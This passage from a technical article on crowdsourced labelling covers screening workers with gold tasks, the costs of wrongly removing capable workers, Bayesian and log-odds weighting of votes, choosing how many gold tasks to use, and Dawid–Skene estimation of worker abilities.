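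The 5% limits the share of capable workers who are removed. A requester can also misread it as the share of removed workers who are capable, which depends on how many workers in the pool are guessing. In a pool of 1,000 where 10% guess and the rest have ability 0.85, the test removes about 96 guessers and 30 capable workers, so about a quarter of the removals are mistakes. If only 2% guess, it removes about 19 guessers and 32 capable workers, so most of the removals are mistakes. If 40% guess, it removes about 384 guessers and 20 capable workers, and only about 5% of the removals are mistakes.

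### Weighing the losses

An error rate of 5% is a convention that doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2013) used a simulation that assigned penalties to mistakes in keeping or removing workers. New workers had error rates of 10%, 20% or 30%. Over 30 rounds of 25 tasks, one rule removed workers whose estimated error rate was above a threshold. A more cautious rule removed them only if the lower end of a confidence interval for their error rate was above the threshold. The penalty was 1 for each worker kept with a 20% error rate, 3 for each kept with a 30% error rate and 5 for each worker removed with a 10% error rate.

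With the best possible threshold, the two rules cost about the same. At most other thresholds the cautious rule cost less, and its cost rose more slowly as the threshold moved away from the best value. This is an advantage because requesters seldom know the best threshold. When Joglekar and colleagues made removing a good worker five times as expensive, the best policy was to remove nobody. But these costs were only illustrative, and the simulated pool contained no guessers, which favours caution.

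The cautious rule still needs a confidence level, and the choice can determine whether a worker is removed. If a worker gets 20 of 30 gold tasks right, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for ability is 0.81, so a requester who needs 0.8 keeps the worker. With a 90% interval, the upper end is 0.79 and the requester removes the worker. The right level depends on the losses from keeping a poor worker and from removing a capable one, which can't be learned from the worker's record.

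Decision theory accounts for the losses directly. At every point, the requester can keep the worker without more tests, replace them or give them another gold task. Coleman shows that, for two possible states of the world, the best policy is to stop when the probability of one state is high enough or low enough and to keep observing in between. The two cut-offs move closer together as observations become more expensive. In Coleman's example, doubling the cost of an observation narrowed the range of probabilities for which observation continues from 0.35–0.57 to 0.41–0.54, and the average number of observations fell from 1.40 to 1.20.

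Under the resulting rule for gold tasks, the requester removes a worker when the expected loss from keeping them instead of hiring an average newcomer exceeds the cost of replacement plus the value of further testing. The value of further testing is how much better off the requester expects to be by testing before deciding than by simply keeping the worker.

Bragg and colleagues count a correct label as +1 and set the penalty for a wrong one at a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy the requester wants. Labels from a worker with exactly that accuracy therefore have an average value of zero. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3, so a worker with ability 0.85 averages 0.4 per label and one who guesses at random averages −1.

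Suppose each worker will give 50 more labels, so a capable worker is worth 20 and a guesser −50. If 10% of the pool guess, an average newcomer is worth 13. Each extra gold task costs 0.5, and the requester is considering four of them. The table shows the expected value of each choice. Replacing a worker is worth 13 minus the cost of recruiting a new one.

| Record and recruiting cost | Keep without testing | Replace now | Four more gold tasks, then decide |
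|---|---|---|---|
| One opening miss, recruiting costs 13 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.8 |
| One opening miss, recruiting costs 8 | 1.1 | 5 | 8.1 |
| Two opening misses, recruiting costs 13 | −18.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Two opening misses, recruiting costs 8 | −18.7 | 5 | 4.6 |

After one miss, more testing is best at either replacement price. After two opening misses, if recruiting a replacement is expensive, the requester should give the worker four more gold tasks and keep them only if they get all four right. If recruiting is cheaper, replacing the worker immediately is slightly better.

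Bragg and colleagues built software that learns from experience when to test workers and when to replace them. It models each worker as skilled or unskilled and allows for workers who stop trying. After each answer, it either gives the worker a gold task or an ordinary task, or replaces them. In simulations, it performed better than a fixed testing rule whether 80%, 50% or 20% of the workers were skilled.

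The researchers also replayed answers from Mechanical Turk workers who had matched phrases to Wikipedia articles. The target accuracy was 0.85. The fixed rule gave each worker seven gold tasks at the start and removed anyone who missed more than one, which removes 28% of workers whose ability is exactly 0.85. On one dataset, the software collected 2,656 labels with 90.8% accuracy, while the fixed rule collected 2,895 with 87.5% accuracy. Having no testing yielded 3,857 labels with 79.8% accuracy. On a second dataset, the software gained less than one percentage point over the fixed rule, because weak workers tended to leave on their own before testing could help.

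As the software learned, it removed workers more often. But its model assumes that the only cost of replacing a worker is testing the new one, and another worker was always available in the replay. For a requester who has trouble recruiting, the best policy would probably wait longer before removing workers.

### When strict rules pay

Replacements are often cheap, though. Suppose that 40% of applicants guess, the rest have ability 0.85, and the requester needs 100 workers. With a 4-of-5 quiz, the requester must test about 174 applicants, and 13 of the 100 admitted will be guessers. A 5-of-5 quiz requires testing about 359 applicants and admits only four or five guessers. At five cents an answer, the stricter quiz costs about $90 instead of $43. If each worker then gives hundreds of labels, the extra $47 is well spent, even though the quiz turns away more than half of the capable applicants.

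Guessers may also do more than their share of the work. Joglekar and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that spammers label a great deal to earn as much as possible. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study in which Mechanical Turk workers labeled the stance of Reddit posts on Brexit, found that several prolific workers submitted labels without reading the text. All of them had met the entry conditions of a 98% approval rate and 1,000 completed tasks. According to the paper, approval rates stay high because many requesters fear poor reviews and so avoid rejecting bad work.

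In response, they deleted the labels of anyone who agreed with the majority of the other labellers less than 25% of the time and had the posts relabelled. They later admitted only workers with at least 20 labels and at least 50% agreement to an approved list. The consequences for a worker were severe, but both agreement cut-offs were low, and the list used a longer record of each worker's labels than most gold quizzes provide.

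*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) offers stronger evidence that lenient screening can ruin a result. Workers rated videos compressed to different degrees, on a scale where zero means no visible difference. One level of compression should have been invisible, but it scored −1.60 without gold questions and −1.92 with the original set of gold questions. With a new set, it scored −0.09. The researchers recommend gold videos whose file data does not match the expected answer, because workers could otherwise pass without watching.

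Of all submissions, 38.8% failed the new questions and were rejected. Accepted participants passed a second, hidden set of gold questions 97.5% of the time. This is good evidence that few careless workers got through, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected submissions came from careful people, because the hidden questions measured accuracy only for accepted submissions.

### Why false removals stay hidden

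Under any removal rule, later gold tasks will probably expose a weak worker who gets in by luck, but a capable worker who fails by bad luck gets no later gold tasks to reveal the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones as well. They showed that people and organisations that repeat what has worked become biased against options that look worse at first than they really are. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the later research, gives the example of people who wrongly distrust others, avoid them, and so never find out that they were wrong.

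Each extra round of testing removes more weak workers, but it also removes more capable ones and reinstates nobody. In the Beta(8, 2) pool of 1,000 workers, one 4-of-5 quiz leaves 226 workers below 0.8 in the pool and removes 65 above 0.8. If everyone who passed takes another five gold tasks with the same pass mark, the number of workers below 0.8 who remain falls to 129, but the total number of workers above 0.8 removed rises to 118.

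Shrinking estimates towards the pool average makes them more accurate, but it doesn't provide new evidence about someone who has left. Giving workers of doubtful ability fewer tasks instead of removing them isn't enough either. Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains when a learner samples a poor-looking option less often, and that most Bayesian learners also end up underestimating an option's value.

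The obvious remedy is to let people try again, but Denrell and March warn that this kind of protection also keeps options that really are poor for longer. If all 275 workers who failed the first quiz took a second one, 54 of the 65 capable workers would pass, but so would 97 of the 210 weaker ones. Whether a second quiz is worthwhile depends on how much harm wrong labels do and how soon hidden gold tasks would identify the weaker workers.

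A requester can estimate how many capable workers failed the quiz by giving a second quiz to a random tenth of those who failed. In this pool, that would be about 27 people, of whom about 15 would pass. If everyone who failed had been guessing on yes-or-no tasks, only about five would pass.

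## How to weight a worker's votes when ability is uncertain

A requester who has kept several workers still has to combine their answers. A majority vote gives a worker who got 15 of 20 gold tasks right the same weight as one who answered only two and got both wrong. A weighted vote uses these scores, but the best weights depend on the workers' true abilities, which are uncertain when workers have answered only a few gold tasks. Developers can also apply such weights to single preference labels when they train a model, without a vote, but the theory comes from voting.

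### Weights for known abilities

Consider a yes-or-no item for which both answers are equally likely beforehand. A worker of ability p says "yes" with probability p if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if it is no. A "yes" from this worker therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. If the workers answer independently, the requester can multiply the factors for all the votes together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

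ln(p/(1 − p))

and the requester chooses the side with the larger total. This is the log-odds weight. No other way of combining the votes has a lower error rate, because for every possible pattern of votes this one picks the more probable answer. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the rule in 1982.

A worker who guesses has ability 0.5 and a weight of 0. Ability 0.6 gives a weight of 0.41, ability 0.8 gives 1.39 and ability 0.9 gives 2.20, so one worker with ability 0.9 outweighs five with ability 0.6 who all vote the other way. A worker with ability below 0.5 has a negative weight, so their "yes" counts towards "no".

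When the two answers are not equally likely, the requester starts the count at the log odds of spam. If a fifth of emails are spam, the count starts at ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, which is equivalent to one extra "legitimate" vote from a worker with ability 0.8. If a worker's accuracy differs between spam and legitimate email, the weight depends on which answer the worker gave. The worker who calls every email legitimate is right 80% of the time but gets a weight of 0, because the worker is equally likely to give that answer for both kinds of email. If there are L possible answers and mistakes are spread evenly among the wrong ones, the requester adds ln(L − 1) to the weight.

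The best weights sometimes let one person's vote decide the outcome regardless of how the others vote. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) gives an example with five experts whose abilities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The last expert's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other four weights combined, so the weighted vote always matches that expert's vote and is right 90% of the time. A majority vote of the five is right only 82% of the time.

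*A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2015) proves that a group's error rate falls roughly exponentially as the sum of its voters' contributions grows. Each voter's contribution is their log-odds weight multiplied by the amount by which their ability exceeds one half. A worker with ability 0.9 contributes 0.88 and a worker with ability 0.6 contributes 0.04, so the better worker contributes as much as about 22 of the weaker ones. Mistaking a good worker for an excellent one can therefore badly distort a vote.

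### Three weights for a short record

Putting the plug-in estimate into the formula gives a worker with three gold tasks right out of three a weight of ln(1/0), which is infinite, and a worker with none right out of two a weight of minus infinity. The first worker then overrules any number of workers with finite weights, just as a worker with 300 right out of 300 would. If two workers with perfect records disagree, the total is undefined. The problem is common even with longer records, since a worker with ability 0.9 has a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten gold tasks right.

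Berend and Kontorovich compared three weights for a worker with k right answers out of m. The first, a cautious weight, is k/m − 1/2. When k/m is near one half, this weight is nearly proportional to the log-odds, and multiplying every worker's weight by the same constant doesn't affect the vote. The weight can't exceed one half, so nobody gets an infinite weight. But it gives an excellent worker too little weight, and it ignores the length of the record, so one right answer out of one gets the same weight as a hundred out of a hundred.

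*Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) also suggests a linear weight as an alternative, on the grounds that log-odds weights rely almost exclusively on highly competent experts.

The second is the plug-in log-odds weight, ln(k/(m − k)), keeping any infinite values. Berend and Kontorovich counted undefined vote totals as errors. They argue that infinite weights do no harm when records are long, because a worker who is perfect on many tasks really is very good. They also proved an upper bound on the probability that the gold scores look good enough to trust but the vote is still wrong. The bound is useless for short records. With five workers, it keeps this probability to 5% only if each worker has answered 10,000 gold tasks.

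The third weight starts from a Beta(a, b) prior:

ln((a + k)/(b + m − k))

A worker's weight is the log-odds of the posterior mean of their ability, which is finite for every gold-standard record. Berend and Kontorovich proved that if workers' abilities come from the prior, no rule based on the votes and gold scores has a lower average error rate than voting with these weights. As a worker's record grows, the weight approaches the log-odds of their true ability.

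They then simulated votes among five experts who had all answered the same number of test questions. In one experiment they fixed the experts' abilities at 0.5025, 0.5074, 0.7368, 0.7728 and 0.9997. They chose these values by searching for the group in which the cautious weight would lose most compared with the best possible weights. Under the cautious weight, the two fairly good experts together count for as much as the near-perfect one, and both are wrong at once about 6% of the time. With very few test questions, the Bayesian weight did best and the plug-in weight did worst. From about 13 questions onwards, the plug-in weight beat the other two.

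The other experiment drew new abilities for every trial, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The Bayesian weight was always the best of the three, and the plug-in weight became better than the cautious one at about 60 questions.

The experiments differ in who gets a perfect score. In the fixed group, the near-perfect expert almost always gets 13 out of 13, while each of the two fairly good experts has less than a 4% chance. The infinite weight therefore nearly always goes to the person who should decide alone. Most random groups have no such expert, so perfect scores often go to people who are merely good. The Bayesian weight also had an advantage in the second experiment because the abilities were drawn from the uniform prior it used. In the first experiment, that prior described the group poorly, and the guarantee of optimality did not apply.

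Neither group looks much like a real pool of workers. In the second, half of the experts are worse than a coin flip on average, and a simple majority vote was right only half the time. A requester therefore can't adopt 13 and 60 as thresholds.

### A vote among three workers

When workers have answered only a few gold tasks, the choice of weighting rule can change which answer wins. Worker A, who got 3 of 3 gold tasks right, answers "yes" to an ordinary task. Worker B, who got 15 of 20 right, and worker C, who got 0 of 2, answer "no". The table shows each worker's weight under several rules and, where the rule gives one, the probability that the chosen answer is correct.

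| Weighting rule | A (3 of 3), "yes" | B (15 of 20), "no" | C (0 of 2), "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in log-odds | infinite | 1.10 | minus infinity | yes |
| Cautious weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 | yes |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 1.39 | 0.98 | −1.10 | yes (82%) |
| Beta(4, 1) prior | 1.95 | 1.15 | 0.29 | yes (62%) |
| Beta(8, 2) prior | 1.70 | 1.19 | 0.69 | no (54%) |
| 10% guessers, the rest with ability 0.85 | 1.68 | 1.69 | 0.65 | no (66%) |

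With the Beta(8, 2) prior, the two "no" votes total 1.88 and beat A's 1.70. C missed both gold tasks but still gets a positive weight, because most workers in such a pool are good and two misses are not enough to show that C is worse than chance.

The uniform prior produces a confident "yes" because it reverses C's vote. This prior assumes that half of the workers do worse than a coin flip, although researchers often choose it to avoid assuming anything about them. After two misses, C has an 88% chance of being below 0.5 under this prior, so C's "no" becomes evidence for "yes". Under Beta(8, 2), that chance is only 11%.

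A negative weight can make sense for a worker who has misread the instructions and swapped the two labels. But two gold tasks are rarely enough to show this. Abramowitz and Mattei also point out that experts who know their weight is negative might reverse their votes. Many voting models therefore don't allow negative weights. Under the uniform prior, setting C's weight to zero lowers the probability of "yes" from 82% to 60%.

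The weaker Beta(4, 1) prior has the same mean as Beta(8, 2), but it lets A's perfect score and C's misses move their weights further, which changes the result. Only close votes change in this way, so the exact strength of the prior still makes little difference to the accuracy of combined labels, as found earlier. For close votes, a prior learned from the pool is the best guide. If it gives one answer a probability of 54%, the requester probably needs another label.

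### When the spread of the posterior matters

For one vote on one item, the Bayesian weight depends only on the probability that the worker is right this time. Averaging over the worker's possible abilities gives exactly the posterior mean, so a worker with an estimated ability of 0.67 gets the same weight whether they are almost certainly mediocre or could be either a guesser or an expert. C's two misses lead to nearly the same mean in the Beta(8, 2) pool as in the pool with guessers, so the weights are also close, at 0.69 and 0.65.

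The spread starts to matter when a requester judges several of a worker's answers together. Suppose ten emails come from one sender, who is either a spammer or not, and C marks all ten as legitimate. C's estimated ability is 2/3, so a single vote gives odds of 2 to 1, and multiplying ten votes as if they were independent would give 1,024 to 1. But all ten votes depend on the same unknown ability, and if it is low, many of them may be wrong. Averaging over the Beta(8, 4) posterior for C's ability gives odds of only 68 to 1. In the pool with guessers, the odds are about 164 to 1, although C's mean ability is almost the same. Even when items have different answers, a worker's agreement with others on one item is evidence about how reliable that worker's vote on the next will be, and joint estimation uses this evidence.

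The spread also affects how confident a requester can be in a whole batch of labels, which matters if the requester has promised a client a minimum accuracy. For single items, posterior means are enough. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) notes that a Bayesian vote is perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. If C labels 100 items, the requester should expect about 67 correct labels. The standard deviation of that number would be about 5 if C's ability were known to be 2/3, but it is about 14 under the Beta(8, 4) posterior. In the pool with guessers, the number is likely to be close to either 50 or 85.

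The spread matters again when the requester decides whom to test next. In the vote among A, B and C, the Beta(8, 2) prior gave "no" a lead of only 0.18. One more gold task for A or B can't reverse the result, whatever the answer. But if C misses another gold task, C's weight drops from 0.69 to 0.47 and the result changes to "yes". A worker with the same mean of 2/3 but ten times as much evidence would start with the same weight as C, but another miss would lower it only to 0.67, and "no" would still win.

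### Penalising uncertainty directly

Some methods give less weight to any worker with a short record, whatever that worker's estimated ability. Li, Li and colleagues (2014) developed one such method, CATD, in *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data*, for data in which most contributors provide only a few answers. They objected to using the same prior for everyone because its strength is hard to choose and one prior may not suit all contributors.

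CATD treats each contributor's errors as random deviations around the truth and estimates their variance. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the variance and sets the weight to one divided by the interval's upper end, which is roughly the largest variance consistent with the data. In an example from the paper, two contributors have an estimated variance of 0.1, one from 200 answers and the other from 2. The upper ends of their intervals are 0.12 and 3.95, so the first contributor gets about 32 times the weight of the second.

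Li and colleagues tested CATD on answers from a play-along app for the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. The 38,196 players gave 221,653 answers, fewer than six each on average. The method had no gold answers, so it started from provisional combined answers and repeatedly revised both the answers and the weights. It got 4.9% of the questions wrong, compared with 9.8% for plain voting and 8.7% for the best of five other methods that estimate reliability. Two of those five did worse than plain voting.

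The researchers also ran simulations with numerical answers to test whether the confidence limit was responsible. Using the estimated variance instead of its upper limit increased the average error by 64% to 109%. In two of the four scenarios, the method then did worse than taking the median answer.

This is good evidence that ignoring record length is harmful. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian weights, because none of the five competing methods in the quiz test learned a prior from the pool as described earlier. Bayesian weights can differ greatly from CATD's. Under Beta(8, 2), a worker with 2 right out of 3 gets a weight of 1.20 and B, with 15 out of 20, gets 1.19, because their posterior means are almost equal. CATD's formula, applied to the same gold scores, gives B about nine times the other worker's weight.

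If newcomers resemble the rest of the pool, the Bayesian weights are better for single votes, and CATD gives good answers from newcomers too little weight. But if people who leave early are worse than those who stay, as in the study of task abandonment by Han, Roitero and colleagues, some penalty for a short record is justified. A requester could get the same effect by learning a separate prior for workers with short histories.

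Like the plug-in weight, CATD's formula has trouble with perfect records. It divides by the sum of squared errors, which is zero for a worker with 3 right out of 3. A requester therefore needs to adjust the method before using it with short gold records, many of which are perfect.

### How much errors in the weights cost

Small errors in the weights often make no difference. Ignoring ties, three workers with positive weights can produce only four voting rules. Either the majority wins or one particular worker always decides. Changing a weight affects the result only if it moves the group from one rule to another. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, describe the accuracy of a vote as a staircase, which stays level while an estimate changes a little and then suddenly drops.

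Their numerical example with four voters suggested that overestimating someone's ability usually does more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose three workers each have ability 0.8, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The requester can estimate one worker's ability as low as 0.51 without reducing accuracy, because that worker's vote still breaks ties between the other two. But if the requester estimates one worker's ability at 0.95, that worker outweighs the other two combined, and accuracy falls to 80%.

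The plug-in weight causes this mistake. If these three workers each answer three gold tasks, there is more than a one in three chance that exactly one of them gets a perfect score and decides the vote alone. Shrinkage makes this overestimate much less likely.

Bai and colleagues also proved that if each estimate equals the average ability of the workers who receive it, the vote accuracy a requester calculates is correct on average, however much true abilities vary around the estimates. Posterior means based on a correct prior meet this condition, but plug-in estimates don't. In the Beta(8, 2) pool, workers who get 3 out of 3 gold tasks right have an average ability of 0.85, but their plug-in estimate is 1, so a requester who used it would believe these workers were always right.

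Weighting also helps less in some pools than in others. Abramowitz and Mattei cite a study by Baharad and colleagues in which the best weights often did little better than equal ones, depending on how much the experts' abilities varied. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that, for AI judges only slightly better than chance, log-odds weights improve a standard bound on the error rate by an amount proportional to the variance of the judges' accuracies. In simulations of independent AI judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that learned weights brought meaningful gains when the judges differed in quality.

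The majority vote of three workers chosen at random from the Beta(8, 2) pool is correct 89.6% of the time. If each has answered five gold tasks, Bayesian weights improve this by less than 0.2 percentage points, because one worker outweighs the other two in only about 7% of groups. The gain is larger in a pool where 40% of workers guess and the rest have ability 0.85. A majority of three is correct 80% of the time in that pool, and a requester who knew which workers were guessing could raise this to 85%.

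### Choosing a few good workers

A requester can also use gold scores to choose who labels an item, which often helps more than weighting votes. In the Beta(8, 2) pool, about 40% of workers get all five gold tasks right, and their average ability is 0.87. A majority vote of three such workers is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for three random workers and 94% for five random workers.

*Cheaper and Better* gives a method for choosing a group of workers. For yes-or-no tasks, a worker who gets k of m gold tasks right scores (2k/m − 1)² minus four times the estimated variance of k/m. With ten gold tasks, the score is 0.60 for nine right, 0.29 for eight and 0.07 for seven. The method adds workers from the highest score down, divides each group's total score by the square root of its size, and picks the group with the highest result. If three workers have nine right, adding one with eight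 raises the result from 1.039 to 1.044, but adding one with seven lowers it to 0.933.

In a simulation, *Cheaper and Better* tested 31 workers on ten gold questions each and had them label 1,000 items. The method always chose fewer than ten workers, and their combined labels were more accurate than those of larger groups of the highest scorers. Leaving out the variance term led to slightly larger groups and slightly worse labels. However, the estimated variance is zero for a perfect score, so a worker who scores 3 out of 3 gets no penalty for uncertainty. This problem was less severe in the simulation because every worker took the same ten-question test.

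With the right weights, adding a worker with some ability can't make the labels worse, because a weak vote gets a small weight and changes the result only when it should. Extra workers did harm in the simulation in *Cheaper and Better* because the weights came from noisy scores. The paper used linear weights, since log-odds weights can grow to infinity, and the average worker in its simulated pool was barely better than a coin flip. In a stronger pool with Bayesian weights, the main reason to use fewer workers is to save money.

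Selection also has drawbacks that weighting avoids. In the Beta(8, 2) pool, about 564 of every 1,000 workers have ability above 0.8, and choosing only workers who score five out of five leaves out about 247 of them. The selected workers may also be too few to label everything. Li and colleagues tested selection by activity on city population figures from Wikipedia. They removed contributors who had provided less than 1% as many figures as the most active one. This discarded 21% of the figures and left 12% of the entries with none, and the remaining estimates became less accurate as they removed more contributors. Giving those contributors a small weight would have kept their figures for entries that had nothing better.

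## How many gold tasks to use, and what ordinary tasks add

Removing, weighting and selecting workers all depend on gold scores, so a requester has to decide how many gold tasks to buy. One way is to start from the precision needed. Estimating an ability of 0.8 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61

gold tasks. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 takes about 246. A Beta(8, 2) prior, which is worth ten answers, reduces the 61 only to about 50.

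In the four label collections that Paun and colleagues compared, the median worker gave between 13 and 20 labels in total, so most workers could not have supplied 61 gold answers even if every task had been gold. A requester who only wants to tell capable workers from guessers needs far fewer, about ten gold tasks per worker with Wald's test. A more precise estimate requires using the ordinary tasks as well.

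### The square-root rule

Each gold task also uses up an answer that could have gone to an ordinary task. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) works out the best balance between gold and ordinary tasks when the answers are numbers, such as price guesses. In its simplest model, each answer is the true value plus the worker's own constant bias plus random noise with variance σ². The requester estimates a worker's bias from k gold tasks, subtracts it from the worker's ordinary answers, and then averages the r corrected answers to each ordinary task.

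The estimated bias has a variance of σ²/k, which adds to the noise in each answer. Averaging over r workers divides the total by r, so the mean squared error is

(σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)

Using more gold tasks shrinks the second factor, but never below one, and leaves fewer labels for each item. If every worker answers ℓ tasks in total, r is proportional to ℓ − k, and the error is lowest when k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, which is slightly less than the square root of ℓ. The results for 25 tasks per worker are as follows.

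| Gold tasks out of 25 | Ordinary tasks left | Error compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 40% higher |
| 2 | 23 | 10% higher |
| 3 | 22 | 2% higher |
| 4 | 21 | lowest |
| 5 | 20 | 1% higher |
| 6 | 19 | 3% higher |
| 10 | 15 | 23% higher |
| 15 | 10 | 79% higher |

Four gold tasks is best, and the rule of thumb √25 = 5 is almost as good. Even with four, the 25 answers are equivalent to only about 17 from workers whose biases the requester already knows. Four answers go to gold tasks, and the remaining uncertainty about the biases has about the same effect as losing another four.

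The best share of gold tasks falls as workers do more tasks, from 2 out of 10 (20%) to 9 out of 100 (9%) and 19 out of 400 (5%). By this rule, the flat 10–30% that Bragg and colleagues found to be typical is too much for the busiest workers. If workers differ in how noisy they are instead of in their biases, the factor becomes 1 + 2/k, and the best number of gold tasks out of 25 is five. If they differ in both, the factor becomes 1 + 3/k, and the best number is six. These two formulas are accurate only when r and k are large.

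A majority vote on yes-or-no items works without any gold tasks, whereas in the price model a requester who has no gold tasks can't estimate biases, so the error is infinite. According to the reply to the reviewers of *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, the square-root pattern also holds for a standard model of discrete labels, multiplied by a constant that depends on the model.

That constant can matter more than the square root. Suppose a requester with a Beta(8, 2) pool buys five labels per item, then turns 4 of every 25 tasks into gold. That leaves an average of 4.2 labels per item. If 60% of the items get five labels and the rest get three, majority-vote accuracy falls from 94.2% to 92.4%. Weighting the votes by the gold scores recovers less than 0.2 points. In this pool, gold tasks are worth paying for only if the requester also uses them to remove or select workers. Gold tasks are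 much more useful in the pool where 40% of workers guess, because identifying the guessers there raised accuracy by up to five points with three labels per item.

One reviewer objected that the analysis gives every worker the same number of tasks, when in practice a few people do most of them. The researchers expected their results to extend to unequal workloads, but a requester still doesn't know in advance how long a newcomer will stay. One simple solution is to make roughly the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and 25th tasks gold, and so on, varying the exact positions so that workers can't predict them. The number of gold tasks then stays close to the square root of the number of tasks completed, whenever the worker leaves. But the gaps between gold tasks keep growing. After 400 tasks, the next one is about 40 tasks away, and a worker who has stopped trying can submit many bad answers before reaching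 it.

### Estimating abilities and answers together

Ordinary tasks also carry information about workers, because people who are usually right tend to agree with each other. Joint estimation uses this agreement to infer workers' abilities and the unknown answers at the same time. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model, which describes each worker with the confusion matrix introduced earlier. Dawid and Skene developed it to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). Besides fixed ability and independent errors, the model assumes that an item affects workers' answers only through its true class (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021).

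If the requester knew the tables, working out the answers would be easy, and the reverse is also true. Dawid and Skene's procedure, expectation-maximisation or EM, alternates between the two. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. In the expectation step, the computer calculates how probable each class is for each item. It multiplies the share of all items in that class by the probability, taken from each worker's table, of the label that worker gave. It then rescales the results to add up to one.
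2. In the maximisation step, it re-estimates the tables and the class shares, using these probabilities as fractions of an item. If an email has a 70% chance of being spam, a worker who marked it as spam gets credit for 0.7 of a right answer.

The computer repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose workers A, B and C all label the same 100 yes-or-no items, none of them gold, and each worker is equally accurate on both answers. All three agree on 51 items. The other two outvote A on 11 items, B on 15 and C on 23. If we treat the majority answers as correct, the estimated abilities are 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77. Given these values, A has a 30% chance of being right on the 11 items where A was outvoted, while C has only a 7% chance on the 23 where C was. Re-estimating the abilities using such probabilities for every item gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and after many rounds the estimates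 settle at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

Scoring workers by their agreement with the majority clearly overestimated the ability of every worker except the best one, partly because each worker's own vote counts toward the majority.

Gold tasks fit in easily because the requester sets the probability of the correct answer to 100% in every round, so each gold item counts as a full observation. Some gold or other outside information is necessary because abilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with all the inferred answers reversed, explain the labels on the 100 items exactly as well. Assuming that most workers do better than chance is enough to rule out this mirror image. Paun and colleagues had a similar problem with several classes and used a small sample of gold, such as five items per class, to match the inferred classes to the real ones.

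Two labellers are not enough without gold, because their single rate of agreement can't determine two abilities. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two labellers, both AI models classifying code comments. It used 400 human gold labels to set the starting values for EM, and a prior that favoured correct answers.

### How much gold joint estimation needs

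In the price model, comparing workers on ordinary items could show that one person's guesses run $5 below everyone else's, but not whether the whole crowd guesses too low. Gold is needed only to measure that common error, and every worker's gold answers help to measure it. Liu and colleagues showed that the best number of gold tasks per worker is therefore about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of tasks per worker and n is the number of ordinary items. This assumes as many workers as items and random assignment of items. With 25 tasks per worker, the rule gives about two gold tasks for 100 items and one for 1,000, compared with four when the requester scores workers on gold alone.

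Random assignment matters because it links workers through the items they share. If one group labels only the first half of the items and another labels only the second half, the gold tasks are the only way to compare the groups.

The researchers tested both approaches on two sets of real estimates. In one, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items. In the other, 386 people predicted the points difference in 245 American football games, and the researchers took professional bookmakers' forecasts as the truth. For football, the best number of gold tasks was close to the number the theory predicted. For prices, it was higher than predicted, but the error hardly changed near the best number, so using the predicted number did little harm.

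The students all guessed too low on average, so correcting for bias helped more than weighting people by how noisy they were. The football forecasters had no systematic bias but differed in how noisy they were, and weighting worked better for them. A model that did both was best when each person answered many items, but not always when they answered few, because it had more parameters to estimate.

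Choosing the wrong model can cancel the advantage of joint estimation. Liu and colleagues simulated workers with both biases and different amounts of noise, then analysed the answers with a model that ignored the biases. Joint estimation needed gold for almost half of each worker's tasks, and still had clearly higher error than scoring workers on gold alone. For that simpler method, the best number of gold tasks still matched the theory's prediction. Liu and colleagues recommend using very little gold if the model fits well, and switching to the simpler method or finding a better model if it doesn't. A requester needs some gold to tell which case applies.

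### Confidence intervals from disagreement

EM gives a single estimate of each worker's ability, with no margin of error. It can also stop at a local optimum, although Joglekar and colleagues say this is uncommon in practice. They developed a method that computes a confidence interval for each worker directly from how often workers agree.

Two workers with abilities p and q agree on a yes-or-no item when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Three workers have three such rates, enough to solve for three abilities. If AB stands for the share of items on which A and B agree, and likewise for the other pairs, then

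ability of A = ½ + ½ √[(2AB − 1)(2AC − 1)/(2BC − 1)]

In the example above, A and B agree on 74 of the 100 items, A and C on 66, and B and C on 62. The square root is √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, so A's ability is 0.9, the same as the EM estimate.

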